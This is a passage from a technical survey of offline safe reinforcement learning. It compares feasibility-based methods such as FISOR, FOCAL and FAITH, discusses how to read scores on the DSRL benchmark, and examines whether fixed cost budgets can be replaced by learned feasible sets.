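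A given margin raises the penalty more when the agent has less room to brake. Braking evenly from 20 m/s over $D$ meters incurs a penalty of $4000/D$. From 60 meters, a margin of 0.8 meters raises the penalty only from 66.7 to 67.6. From 30 meters, a margin of 5 meters raises it by a fifth, from 133 to 160. Starts inside the margin are worse off, because the agent treats them as infeasible and stops pursuing reward.

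Another remedy is to blend the two actions. Suppose braking grows steadily from zero at an estimate of $-2$ to full force at $0$. An error of 0.4 then changes the braking by 1.6 m/s² instead of turning it on or off. The car still drifts across the boundary, because every underestimate loses a little distance. Reaching full force 0.4 meters earlier prevents this, so the blend needs only half the margin of the hard switch, but it interferes over a wider region. Blending can also steer the car straight into an obstacle when one policy would pass it on the left and the other on the right. FOCAL's gradual scale avoids this problem because it changes the spread of the samples instead of averaging actions.

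### FAITH: training through the filter

FAITH, published in October 2026, combines the feasibility-dependent objective with a *safety filter*, a module that corrects a proposed action before the agent executes it. A conventional filter replaces the proposal with the closest action that satisfies $Q_h\le 0$. Zhang and colleagues see three problems with this: the closest safe action may be bad for the return later, the search is slow when there are many controls, and an infeasible state has no safe action.

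They replace the search with a network that turns the proposed action $a_{\text{nom}}$ into the executed action $a$. Its training loss is

$$\|a-a_{\text{nom}}\|^2+\lambda\max\{0,\;Q_h(s,a)+\delta\},$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin. Suppose the task policy proposes not to brake, and $Q_h+\delta$ equals 3 minus the deceleration. The loss is lowest at exactly 3 m/s², the gentlest sufficient braking, provided that $\lambda$ is at least 6. If $Q_h+\delta$ is instead 12 minus the deceleration and the brakes manage only 8, no action passes. The same loss then leads to full braking if $\lambda\ge 16$, but only to 5 m/s² if $\lambda=10$. The filter therefore handles both kinds of states without a switch, but it needs a large weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that with a perfectly trained filter the predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most $D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the largest distance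 between two actions. For one control between $-1$ and $1$ this is $4/\lambda$, and for 29 such controls it is $116/\lambda$.

The task policy trains on reward alone, with the filter always in place. It learns that coasting toward the wall ends in hard braking, and that braking early loses less reward. A perfect filter would block every action that leaves the feasible set and no others. It would therefore make unsafe policies safe without changing safe ones, so the best return with the filter would equal the best return that any safe policy can earn. In theory, training with the filter solves the problem of late braking.

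The safety critic learns from stored data, including old unsafe steps. A *backup actor*, which looks for the least harmful action, supplies the next action in the critic's training target. It also sometimes controls the agent during training, so that the data cover its behavior too. At run time, the agent uses only the task policy and the filter.

On the point-mass task, the reward encourages the agent to leave the safe region, so the best safe policy stays at the feasibility boundary. FAITH had no violations from feasible starts and a return of $-220.6$, compared with $-219.4$ for the exact solution. Training the task policy without the filter and adding it only afterward lowered the return to $-230.5$ and the share of safe episodes to 97.5 percent. On a task where a car drives in circles, the same change lowered the return from 19.2 to 9.0. Searching among 1,025 sampled actions instead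 of using the filter network took 18 times as long and was less safe on the car task.

The weight $\lambda$ still has to be tuned. With its maximum set to half the normal value, FAITH worked almost as well on the point mass. With a quarter of the normal value, nearly every episode from a feasible start had a violation. Doubling the maximum kept both tasks free of violations and lowered the average return by less than 1 percent on the point mass and by 7 percent on the car. It is therefore better to set the maximum too high than too low.

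Zhang and colleagues also tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. In the walking task, the humanoid had to follow speed commands while staying out of protected regions. FAITH was safe in 99.95 percent of 4,096 episodes and kept 97 percent of the return of an unfiltered policy. The unfiltered policy was safe in 80 percent of episodes. A conventional filter, which treats the robot as a moving point, was as safe as FAITH at its most cautious settings but kept at most 90 percent of the return. With a looser setting, it matched FAITH's return but had about 12 unsafe episodes, compared with 2 for FAITH.

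FAITH's advantage was smaller when each episode started with a push. It was safe in 85.5 percent of episodes and the best conventional setting in 84.5 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. FAITH's return was also much lower, 80 against 116, because the robot gives up its balance to fall away from the protected region. In episodes where every method failed, the robot's body entered the region by an average of 0.153 meters with FAITH, 0.165 with the best alternative, and 0.253 without a filter. Some of these episodes may have been feasible, since the humanoid's true feasible set is unknown. Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real robot at 50 decisions per second, but they report no failure rates for those runs.

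## Testing the policy and reading its failures

An offline method never acts during training, so its first test comes when the finished policy runs in a simulator. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the standard test, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a public collection of recorded trajectories with a simulator for each task. DSRL scores are easy to misread because they measure average cost per episode, not whether the policy stays safe from every feasible state.

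### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL has 38 datasets from three families of tasks. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 of them. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) lists 16 navigation tasks, in which a point robot or a car must reach goals, press buttons, push a box or drive in circles, each at two levels of difficulty. In the other five, a walking or swimming robot should move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies eight tasks, in which a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged robot runs along a corridor or moves in a circle. Its episodes are shorter, as *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The remaining nine tasks come from the driving simulator MetaDrive and combine three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities. The car incurs a cost when it hits something or leaves the road.

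Each policy gets two scores. If $R$ and $C$ are its average total reward and cost per episode, without discounting, then

$$\text{normalized return}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\qquad \text{normalized cost}=\frac{C}{\kappa},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns in the dataset and $\kappa$ is a cost limit. A policy passes if its normalized cost is at most 1. A return of 1 matches the best recorded trajectory, which may have violated the constraint, so a safe policy may be unable to reach it. A negative return is worse than that of any recorded trajectory.

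The DSRL datasets contain costs but no graded constraint function, so DSRL can't measure the severity of the worst violation, which FISOR and FOCAL are meant to minimize in infeasible states.

### What a pass means

Zheng and colleagues set the cost limit at 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and at 5 for the other two families. On CarPush2, where a car pushes a box past hazards, FISOR passed with a normalized cost of 0.89, or 8.9 cost units per episode. If each violating step costs 1, the car violated the constraint on about nine steps in an average episode.

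The average came from 20 episodes for each of three training runs, for a total of about 534 violating steps. The car may have clipped a hazard for about nine steps in every episode, or it may have avoided hazards in 54 episodes and sat in one for 89 steps in each of the other six. These two policies would get the same score but need quite different repairs.

Whether a policy passes also depends on the cost limit. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the LSPC method, describes the usual DSRL evaluation as testing each method at three limits: 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other families. Zheng and colleagues used limits half as high as the lowest of these, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others. In their test, a policy that simply imitated the data failed CarGoal1 with a normalized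 cost of 1.54, or 15.4 before normalization. At a limit of 20, its normalized cost would have been 0.77 and it would have passed.

A passing average can also hide a failed training run, which matters because people deploy a single trained policy. On CarGoal2, Keswani and colleagues report an average normalized cost of 0.65 for FOCAL, with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs. That is nearly the largest standard deviation possible for three non-negative numbers with that average, so one run must have scored about 1.9 and the other two almost zero. For FISOR on CarGoal1, the average is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.57, which is only possible if at least one run exceeded the limit.

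A policy with no violations in 60 independent episodes could still have a true failure rate of almost 5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 500 episodes, this upper bound drops to 0.6 percent.

### FISOR's results in 2024

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR and six other methods on 26 of the 38 tasks. The table shows the average normalized return and cost of FISOR and four of the other methods for each task family. CDT predicts actions from a target return and a target cost. CPQ treats actions missing from the logged data as unsafe. COptiDICE adjusts how often the policy visits each state and action so that the expected cost stays within the limit.

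| Family | FISOR | Imitation | CDT | CPQ | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 9 tasks | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 6.05 | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.29 / 5.94 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.32 / 5.28 | 0.55 / 7.64 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0.25 / 1.45 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 0.63 / 10.26 |

FISOR was the only method that passed all 26 tasks, and on seven of them no other method passed. It had the highest return of the passing methods on 20 tasks. CPQ also passed every driving task, but with returns below those of the worst recorded drivers. FISOR averaged 1.2 cost units per episode on the driving tasks. If a collision adds 1 unit, this is still far from safe driving.

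On the other six tasks, a method that limits expected cost passed with a higher return than FISOR. On CarRun, COptiDICE had a return of 0.92 and no cost, while FISOR had a return of 0.73 and a normalized cost of 0.14. CDT also did better on both measures on DroneRun, with a return of 0.58 against 0.30 and a cost of 0.30 against 0.55. On the remaining four tasks, the method with the higher return also had a higher cost than FISOR. For example, on the four-legged robot's velocity task, CDT had a return of 0.98 against FISOR's 0.89, but it incurred about nine cost units per episode and FISOR incurred none.

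A limit on expected cost can produce a policy that is both safe and fast, but it did not do so reliably in this test. COptiDICE passed only 2 of the 26 tasks, and CDT passed only 8.

### Results from 2026

Three newer methods have since reported results on DSRL tasks.

| Method | Tasks | Cost limit | Training runs and episodes | Other methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 9 Safety-Gymnasium, 8 Bullet, 9 MetaDrive | 10 and 5 | 3 runs, 20 episodes each | 7 |
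| EpiFlow | 8 Safety-Gymnasium, 8 Bullet, 1 boat task | 10, for reporting only | 5 runs, 500 fixed safe starts | 8 |
| Monotone Viability Learning | 8 Bullet, 9 MetaDrive | 10 | 3 runs, 20 episodes each | 6 |

Only FISOR, CPQ and BCQ-Lag, which puts a Lagrange multiplier on expected cost, appear in all three comparisons. The three new methods were not tested against each other.

FOCAL passed all 26 of its tasks. Keswani and colleagues left out the two box-pushing tasks and added two velocity tasks, one with a hopping robot and one with a walking robot. On Safety-Gymnasium, FOCAL raised the average return from FISOR's 0.33 to 0.47 at the same normalized cost of 0.39. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, the return rose from 0.39 to 0.54 and the cost from 0.10 to 0.17. On MetaDrive, FOCAL did not improve on FISOR. Its return was 0.35 against FISOR's 0.36, and its cost was nearly three times as high, at 0.70.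 LSPC had a much higher return on MetaDrive, 0.59, but failed six of the nine driving tasks.

Monotone Viability Learning had the lowest costs. Wang and Zhang report average returns of 0.56 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.58 on MetaDrive, with normalized costs of 0.04 and 0.03. The cost was at most 1.1 units per episode on all 17 tasks, so the method would also have passed at a limit of 5. However, its policy learns by imitating the highest-return fifth of the recorded trajectories with a cost of at most 10, not by training on a feasibility-dependent objective. The method uses the learned feasible set only to check the policy's actions at run time. These results therefore support learning the feasible set, but they aren't evidence for splitting the training objective.

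EpiFlow had no violations on the eight Bullet tasks, and Tayal and colleagues report that its returns were the highest of any method without violations. On the other nine tasks, its normalized cost was at most 0.10. Its returns were high on some of these tasks (0.93 for a running robot and 0.82 for the boat) but low on others (0.15 for the hopper and −0.14 on CarButton1). Tayal and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to sparse data near the constraint boundary, where small errors can make the return target too high.

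They also ran a more controlled comparison, keeping EpiFlow's policy network but replacing its joint value with FISOR's safety value. The return fell on seven of nine tasks and the cost rose on seven, and neither improved on any task. For the boat, the return fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and the normalized cost rose from 0 to 0.13. This is better evidence for a joint value than EpiFlow's lead over the original FISOR, because the original FISOR also uses a different kind of policy network.

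### One method, three sets of scores

FISOR's scores show why results from different papers can't be compared directly. The table gives its normalized return and its cost per episode, converted to cost units using each paper's stated limit.

| Task | Original FISOR test | EpiFlow comparison | Monotone Viability Learning comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.49 / 8.3 | 0.02 / 0.2 | not tested |
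| AntRun | 0.45 / 0.2 | 0.16 / 0.0 | 0.45 / 7.6 |
| DroneRun | 0.30 / 2.8 | 0.18 / 0.5 | 0.41 / 5.7 |
| EasyDense (driving) | 0.36 / 1.3 | not tested | 0.52 / 12.6 |

Most of the gap between FOCAL's return of 0.61 on CarGoal1 and EpiFlow's 0.02 probably comes from the test setup, because FISOR's return also dropped to 0.02 when Tayal and colleagues tested it. Their choice of starting states may be one reason. On EasyDense, FISOR passed easily in 2024 but failed in Wang and Zhang's comparison, with about ten times the cost. Keswani and colleagues' scores for FISOR match the 2024 scores to two decimals on all 24 shared tasks, so they probably don't come from an independent rerun.

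Some numbers may also be on the wrong scale. Wang and Zhang list the same returns and normalized costs for CPQ as Zheng and colleagues on BallRun, BallCircle, CarCircle and DroneCircle, although one paper states a cost limit of 10 and the other a limit of 5. For both papers to be right, the true costs under the limit of 10 would have to be exactly twice those under the limit of 5 in all four tasks. More likely, someone copied the scores without rescaling them. In that case, CPQ's normalized cost of 1.29 on DroneCircle, which counts as a failure, should be about 0.65 under the limit of 10, which would pass.

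### Splitting the results by starting state

Suppose two policies each have an average cost of 4 over 100 episodes, 10 of which start in infeasible states. The first policy never causes a violation from a feasible start and has a cost of 40 from each infeasible one. The second has a cost of 4 from every start. With a cost limit of 5, both have a normalized cost of 0.8. The first policy needs to get better at recovering, while the second causes avoidable violations in 90 episodes.

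Papers on this design should therefore report results separately for feasible and infeasible starts. On most tasks nobody knows the true label, so the split has to rely on the sign of the learned $V_h$ in the first state. If nothing is random, each combination of label and outcome has a clear meaning:

- **Feasible label, no violation.** The outcome agrees with the label.
- **Feasible label, violation.** Either the label was wrong or the policy made a mistake. This is the most important number to count.
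- **Infeasible label, no violation.** The label was wrong, at least up to the end of the episode.
- **Infeasible label, violation.** The label may be right, but a better policy might have stayed safe.

The report should also include the number of starts with each label, because a critic that labels every state infeasible would never have a violation after a feasible label.

Comparing several methods requires the same starting states and feasibility labels for all of them. EpiFlow's 500 fixed starting states can be used for every method. Researchers can then label a state feasible if any of the methods stayed safe from it, as So and colleagues did for online training. But all of EpiFlow's starting states are initially safe, so its test leaves out agents that begin inside a hazard.

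### Infeasible states labeled feasible

The typical symptom is that the agent pursues reward until just before the violation, and the critic's label turns positive late or not at all. At 20 m/s, the label for the braking car should turn positive 25 meters from the wall. If it turns positive at 10 meters, the critic is 15 meters late.

Of the steps at which FOCAL's critic rated the chosen action as feasible, 3 percent on CarCircle, 6 percent on DroneRun and 10 percent on AntCircle were followed by a violation in the same episode.

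Restarting the simulator shortly before a violation, from a state the critic labeled feasible, can show whether the label was wrong or the policy made a mistake later. The restarted run uses a policy that optimizes only for safety. If this policy avoids a violation, the label was right and the original policy made the mistake. If it keeps failing, the label is probably wrong, although a better policy might have succeeded. The likely causes of a wrong label are the scale of $h$, the discount or a missing safety margin. Mistakes by the policy are more likely to come from its training or from how actions are chosen at run time.

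Sometimes a policy fails because of its training data. Without recorded violations, $h$ is $-1$ everywhere, so the critic cannot learn where the boundary lies. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that FISOR failed all 17 tasks in this setting, with an average normalized cost of 10.70. When they added violations simulated with a learned model of the environment and a cost function written by a language model, FISOR passed 15 of the 17 tasks and its average cost fell to 0.60.

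### Feasible states labeled infeasible

An agent with this problem gives up reward unnecessarily. It brakes, hesitates or turns back while its $V_h$ is positive, and no violation follows.

This error is easier to prove than the previous one because one safe episode is enough. Keswani and colleagues ran FOCAL for 20,000 steps on each of two velocity tasks and saw no violations. Yet the critic rated the chosen action as infeasible in 9 percent of the steps with the four-legged robot and in 20 percent with the swimmer. All of those ratings were wrong, at least up to the end of the episode.

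The next step is to look at the recorded actions near the false alarms. If few of those actions were safe, the expectile lies well above the true minimum, as with the drivers who rarely brake, and a higher $\tau$ should remove some of the alarms. If most of the actions were safe, the network probably fits the data poorly there.

A low return alone doesn't prove that the labels are too cautious. Keswani and colleagues also trained FOCAL on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. The cost stayed at zero on all three tasks they tried, but the return fell from 0.81 to 0.46 for the four-legged robot and from 0.83 to 0.27 for the hopper. Perhaps the critic became too cautious because its training data covered less of the boundary, or perhaps the removed trajectories were the fastest ones. Comparing the number of false alarms before and after the removal would help to distinguish these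 explanations.

### No return from the infeasible set

An agent that can't return to safe states incurs cost for many consecutive steps. The six bad episodes in the CarPush2 example, with 89 steps each, would show this pattern. It is visible in a plot of cost over time but not in the average cost.

The direct test of recovery is to start episodes in infeasible states, including some inside a hazard, and measure how many agents reach a state with $V_h\le 0$ within a fixed number of steps. The worst violation and the total cost along the way also matter, because an agent could recover quickly by passing through a worse hazard. DSRL's score doesn't include this recovery rate. Zheng and colleagues show individual recoveries in their navigation example, but not how often FISOR recovers on the benchmark.

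The test should start in states from which a return to safety is possible. If an agent recorded in the datasets entered a hazard and drove out again, its states inside the hazard qualify. Where no return is possible, as for the car 20 meters from the wall, the test should compare the severity of the violation with what a safety-only policy achieves.

If the agent stays in the hazard even though recorded agents left it, the cause may be that the worst-violation objective scores leaving and staying equally. A summed cost would break this tie.

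### Low reward despite zero cost

On the swimmer's velocity task, FISOR had zero cost and a return of −0.04, slightly below that of the worst recorded trajectory. This counts as a pass under DSRL. A swimmer that barely moves will rarely exceed the speed limit, but FOCAL's return of 0.13, also at zero cost, shows that a safe policy can do at least somewhat better.

When an agent is slow, false alarms are the first thing to check. If it is slow even in states it labels feasible, the next thing to check is the rule that picks among sampled actions, which one can change without retraining. Keswani and colleagues found that going from 1 to 64 candidate actions lowered FOCAL's return on the walker from 0.75 to 0.69 and its normalized cost from 0.50 to 0.31. On the hopper, going from 1 to 16 raised the return from 0.50 to 0.83 and cut the cost to zero. More candidates can therefore raise or lower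 the return, and a few test episodes are enough to find out which.

The reward critic's estimates may also include reward that the agent can't safely collect, like the 100 points in the robot example. You can test this by comparing the critic's predicted return at feasible starts with the discounted return the policy earns there. If the prediction is much higher, training the critic without unsafe transitions should help.

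Finally, a return of 1 may be out of reach for any safe policy, so it would be more informative to compare the policy's return with that of the best zero-cost trajectory. But such trajectories may be rare. In the datasets for the three tasks that Keswani and colleagues retrained on, fewer than 3 percent of trajectories had zero cost.

### When the world is random

All of these tests assume that a given action in a given state always has the same result. If it doesn't, $V_h\le 0$ is ambiguous, because the same policy can produce many trajectories, each with its own worst constraint value.

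Suppose the car is 30 meters from the wall at 20 m/s, and there may be ice on the road. On a dry road it stops with 5 meters left, so the worst value of $h$ is $-5$. On ice it can brake at only 4 m/s² and needs 50 meters, so the worst value is $+20$. A network that fits the average outcome learns

$$V_h=-5(1-p)+20p,$$

where $p$ is the chance of ice. This is at most zero as long as $p$ is at most 20 percent. The critic would call the state feasible even if the car crashed one time in five.

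With the values that FISOR and FOCAL use, $-1$ and 25, the same average is $26p-1$ before discounting, so the label turns positive only when the risk exceeds 3.8 percent. With 1 in place of 25, this threshold would be 50 percent. The scale of $h$ therefore affects both the accepted risk and how far ahead the critic can detect a violation. Discounting also raises the threshold. With the original values and $\gamma=0.99$, a possible violation 100 steps away can have a probability of 10 percent before the label turns positive.

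The label also does not limit the total risk. If a shortcut has a 3 percent chance of a violation and the agent is completely safe afterward, its safety action value is $26\cdot0.03-1=-0.22$, so it passes the check. An agent that takes such a shortcut 100 times has a 95 percent chance of at least one violation, even though every action passed.

A stricter definition avoids the averaging. Wang and Zhang call a state viable only if some policy has zero probability of ever violating the constraint from there. But if every action has some chance of failing, no state may qualify. Their classifier only approximates this definition, because it counts a state as viable if at least 10 percent of the recorded steps from there turned out well. A state could reach 10 percent because one action in ten is reliably safe, or because every action works only one time in ten. At run time, the check on individual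 actions should catch the second case, since it requires an estimated success rate of 99 percent.

Another option is to plan for the worst possible outcome of each action. Tayal and colleagues, who assume deterministic dynamics, point out that a fixed dataset can't reveal this outcome because the data include only one next state for each step. RESPO's reachability estimation function at least expresses the risk as a probability instead of mixing it into the scale of $h$.

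When the environment is stochastic, a single crash or safe episode can't show whether a state was labeled correctly, so the tester has to run many episodes from each start state and compare violation rates. With values of $-1$ for safe states and 25 for violations, and little discounting, a learned value of $V_h$ corresponds to a risk of $(V_h+1)/26$. If the safest available policy fails far more often than that, the critic is too optimistic.

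## Does the design remove the cost budget?

The benchmark needs a cost limit to decide which policies pass, but FISOR's training doesn't use one. Zheng and colleagues present this as a main advantage of the design, because nobody has to decide in advance how much cost the agent may incur.

### The case against choosing a number

They argue that a positive budget permits violations, including avoidable ones, and that the best budget varies from task to task, so finding it takes trial runs or knowledge of the environment. In contrast, they argue, the rule "never violate the constraint from a feasible state" contains no number, so it can stay the same for a car and a drone. Yu and colleagues and Ganai and colleagues also complain about having to find the best budget for each task.

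The braking car shows why no single budget fits every task. In the earlier example, where one start in ten is lost, no policy can push the expected cost below 0.1, and a budget of 0.15 allows avoidable crashes. If three starts in ten are lost, the minimum is 0.3, and the same budget is impossible to meet. In general, the lowest budget that any policy can meet is

$$\kappa_{\min}=\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\big[V_c^*(s_0)\big],$$

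where $V_c^*$ is the lowest achievable cost value from each start.

A budget of exactly $\kappa_{\min}$ would rule out every avoidable violation. No policy can have a lower cost than $V_c^*$ from any start, so the average can only equal $\kappa_{\min}$ if the policy does as well as possible from practically all of them. In a deterministic environment, the best policy under this budget also solves RESPO's problem. But computing the budget requires knowing what is avoidable from each start, and small errors matter. If the correct budget is 0.1, then with a budget of 0.11 the car may crash avoidably once in a hundred episodes, and with 0.09 the problem has no solution. The design doesn't need this average because it learns which individual states are feasible.

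To test how much the choice of budget matters, Zheng and colleagues trained several methods that limit expected cost, using three cost limits in three environments. Most methods' results depended heavily on the limit, and a smaller limit sometimes led to a higher final cost. FISOR needed no limit and passed all 26 benchmark tasks with the same settings.

This is good evidence that the older methods are hard to tune. It is weaker evidence against budgets themselves, because a method whose cost rises when its limit falls isn't meeting its limit. The comparison was also uneven. Zheng and colleagues varied the most important setting of the other methods, but for FISOR they varied only the expectile and the number of action candidates, not the scale of $h$ or the discount, which are the settings closest to a budget.

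### Why not set the budget to zero?

A budget of zero also seems to need no tuning. In theory, it even expresses the right constraint for feasible states.

When Ganai and colleagues replaced RESPO's objective with a cost budget of zero, using PPO-Lagrangian, the policy earned almost no reward. PPO-Lagrangian puts one multiplier on the expected cost of the whole policy.

The multiplier's update rule can explain this result. Each update changes the multiplier in proportion to the expected cost minus the budget. With a budget of zero, this difference is never negative, so the multiplier never falls. In the braking example, the expected cost is always at least 0.1. If each update adds the expected cost to the multiplier, the multiplier reaches at least 100 after 1,000 updates and keeps growing.

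The cars that start 30 meters from the wall have the same multiplier. With exact values, they could still choose the highest return among policies that never crash. But at a weight of 100, an error of 0.01 in the estimated cost counts as much as one unit of return, so the agent acts on differences in cost that may not exist.

Treating infeasible states separately removes the cause of this growth. In RESPO, infeasible starting states have little weight in the multiplier's updates, so they hardly affect it. Ganai and colleagues also tested Feasible Actor-Critic, which gives each state its own multiplier but has a budget of zero and doesn't estimate feasibility. It was generally too cautious and got less reward. Their results therefore support separating feasible from infeasible states. They don't show that the safety value needs both positive and negative signs, because RESPO uses the cost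 value and a constraint function that is never negative.

The evidence for a signed value comes from FISOR, whose returns fell on all eight robot tasks in the earlier test when $V_c$ replaced $V_h$. A signed value tolerates some estimation error. If $h$ is $-1$ in every safe state, the exact $V_h$ of a feasible state is $-1$, and the state looks infeasible only if the estimate is too high by more than 1. The exact $V_c$ of the same state is 0, so any overestimate makes it look infeasible.

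An infeasible set that is too large explains the lower returns, but not the higher cost on six of the eight tasks. The normalized cost rose from 0.55 to 5.12 on DroneRun and from 0.11 to 2.16 on CarCircle. An agent that wrongly classifies its state as infeasible tries to reduce future violations, which should at least keep the cost down. Perhaps the estimated costs of different actions were so similar that estimation errors determined which action looked safest.

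Counting a state as feasible when $V_c$ is below, say, 1 would allow for small errors, but that threshold is a cost budget. A signed safety value avoids this because zero can serve as the threshold even when the estimate is slightly wrong.

Removing the budget doesn't by itself make a method easy to tune, though. Zheng and colleagues also adapted RCRL to fixed datasets by adding a term that keeps the policy close to the logged actions. This version uses $V_h$ and has no budget, but even after careful tuning it failed 13 of the 26 tasks, and its return was at most 0.02 on the 13 it passed. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training the policy, critics and multiplier together. FISOR's separate training steps therefore probably contribute as much as the missing budget to its success with one group of settings.

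### The settings that remain

Every method in this family still has numbers that someone must choose. FISOR has all the ones listed in the table except the multiplier cap, which RCRL and RESPO use.

| Setting | What it controls | Stands in for a budget? | Evidence that it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of $h$ | How early a violation shows up in the safety value, and how much risk passes as safe | Yes, if outcomes are random | Same value on 26 tasks, but not for imitation |
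| Discount | How early a violation shows up | Partly | Same value on 26 tasks |
| Cap on $\lambda$ | How much return outweighs one unit of violation | Yes | None, and it depends on the units of reward |
| Expectile | How rare safe actions can be in the data | No | Same value on 26 tasks |
| Temperatures | How far the policy moves away from the logged actions | No | Same values on 26 tasks |
| Number of candidates | How much caution the agent adds at run time | Partly | Same value on 26 tasks |

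The cap on the multiplier comes closest to a budget, because it limits how much return the agent will give up to reduce violations by one unit. It may be harder to choose than an easily understood budget such as "at most five violations per episode", because a cap of 250 units of return per unit of violation means little without knowing both scales.

The scale of $h$ is a hidden budget only in a stochastic environment, where it determines the accepted risk. In a deterministic environment, a poor scale or discount can still cause crashes, but nobody would choose a worse setting to get more reward. The same is true of the expectile. A poor choice makes the agent misjudge which states are feasible, whereas a budget sets how much harm the designer will accept.

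Zheng and colleagues varied the expectile and the number of candidates on CarPush1, a box-pushing task. A larger expectile and fewer candidates made the policy more aggressive, and the opposite changes made it more conservative. Neither setting had much effect on whether the policy met the safety requirement. They chose an expectile of 0.9 and 16 candidates because these values gave good results for both safety and return, and used them throughout. However, a test on one task is limited evidence that these settings don't affect safety elsewhere. In FOCAL's tests, the number of candidates changed the cost considerably.

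The 26 tasks are better evidence that FISOR's settings transfer, since they include robots, drones and cars in traffic. FISOR also met the safety requirements when Zheng and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the data, although it became slightly less safe. But transfer is easier on this benchmark because $h$ has the same two values, $-1$ and 25, in every task. With a real constraint function, $h$ might be in meters to an obstacle in one task and degrees above a temperature limit in another, and the ratio between violations and safety margins would differ.

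Zheng and colleagues changed the violation value even within the same benchmark, setting it to 1 instead of 25 when they applied FISOR to imitation learning on three driving tasks. By the earlier calculation, this shortens the warning before a violation from 324 steps to 68. They acknowledge that FISOR has more settings to tune than other methods, but say its performance isn't sensitive to them. However, they could choose 25 without running the policy, whereas tuning a cost budget usually takes trial runs, which may be impossible in a safety-critical system.

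### When a budget is the right specification

Some costs matter only in total. A delivery robot uses fuel whenever it moves, so if any fuel use counted as a violation, the only policy without violations would be to stay parked. Gearbox wear and delays that customers tolerate up to a point are similar. If each minute of delay counted as a violation, every late trip would be infeasible from the start, and the robot would ignore all its other goals to save a few seconds. In such cases the designer wants to limit the total, so removing the budget would remove part of the task.

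It also matters whether the total applies to each trip or to an average over many trips. A company that pays for the fuel of a whole fleet can let one robot use more if another uses less. A drone that runs out of charge mid-flight can't make up for it by using less on another flight, so it needs a limit on each flight.

Yu and colleagues show how RCRL can handle a limit of this second kind. They put the remaining budget $\eta$ into the state and set $h=-\eta$, which becomes positive once the agent has exceeded the budget. Suppose a drone has battery power for 10 minutes. If the nearest landing site is 12 minutes away, even the best policy exceeds the budget by 2 minutes, so $V_h^*=2$ and the state is infeasible. If the site is 8 minutes away, $V_h^*=-2$ and the drone has 2 minutes to spare for a detour. There is still a budget, but the battery's capacity determines it, so nobody has to tune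 it.

### Budget-Conditioned Reachability

In March 2026, Brahmanage and Kumar published a more general way to combine the two approaches, Budget-Conditioned Reachability. It keeps the idea of learning in advance which states and actions are acceptable, but makes the answer depend on a budget $\delta$. The acceptable states are

$$\mathcal S(\delta)=\{s: V_c^*(s)\le\delta\},$$

and in each of them the agent may take any action with $Q_c^*(s,a)\le\delta$. Here $Q_c^*$ is the lowest achievable discounted cost after that first action. At $\delta=0$, $\mathcal S(\delta)$ is exactly the feasible set. A larger $\delta$ adds states from which some violation is unavoidable but the agent can still keep the total within the budget.

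The budget changes after every step. In a deterministic world, the update is

$$\delta'=\frac{\delta-c}{\gamma}.$$

With $\delta=5$, a cost of $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the new budget is $(5-1)/0.9\approx4.44$. The division by $\gamma$ is necessary because the discounted sum multiplies the total cost from the next step onward by 0.9. A future cost of 4.44 therefore counts as 4 today, which brings the total to 5 with the 1 already incurred.

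To see why this keeps the total within the budget, rewrite the update as $c_t=\delta_t-\gamma\delta_{t+1}$. In the discounted sum of all costs, the intermediate budgets cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c_t=\delta_0-\gamma^{T+1}\delta_{T+1}.$$

An allowed action always leads to a state with $V_c^*(s')\le\delta'$, so the agent has an allowed action there too and the budget never becomes negative. The total cost is therefore at most $\delta_0$. Brahmanage and Kumar also prove the converse, that every deterministic policy that stays within the budget uses only allowed actions. In a deterministic world, the restriction therefore doesn't exclude any good policy.

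However, the update can make the budget too large to restrict the agent. If a step has zero cost, the budget grows from 5 to 5.56. After seven such steps it is about 10.5, and every action is allowed from then on, because even an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every later step has a discounted total of only 10. This is correct for a discounted budget, but it would be a poor way to ration fuel, because a liter burned later depletes the supply as much as a liter burned now.

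### Budgets when outcomes are random

The simple update can fail if an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose the agent again has a budget of 5, and an action costs 1 and leads with equal probability to a good state with $V_c^*=0$ or a bad state with $V_c^*=8$. With $\gamma=0.9$,

$$Q_c^*=1+0.9\cdot\frac{0+8}{2}=4.6,$$

so the action is within the budget. Afterward the agent has a budget of 4.44 in either state. In the bad state it needs at least 8, so no action is allowed.

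Brahmanage and Kumar therefore give the agent whatever the next state requires, plus its share of the unused budget:

$$\delta'=V_c^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The unused part is $(5-4.6)/0.9\approx0.44$. The new budget is 0.44 in the good state and 8.44 in the bad one, so an unlucky agent gets a larger budget, but the average is still 4.44. The agent always has an allowed action, and the expected cost stays within the original limit, but a single episode can cost much more.

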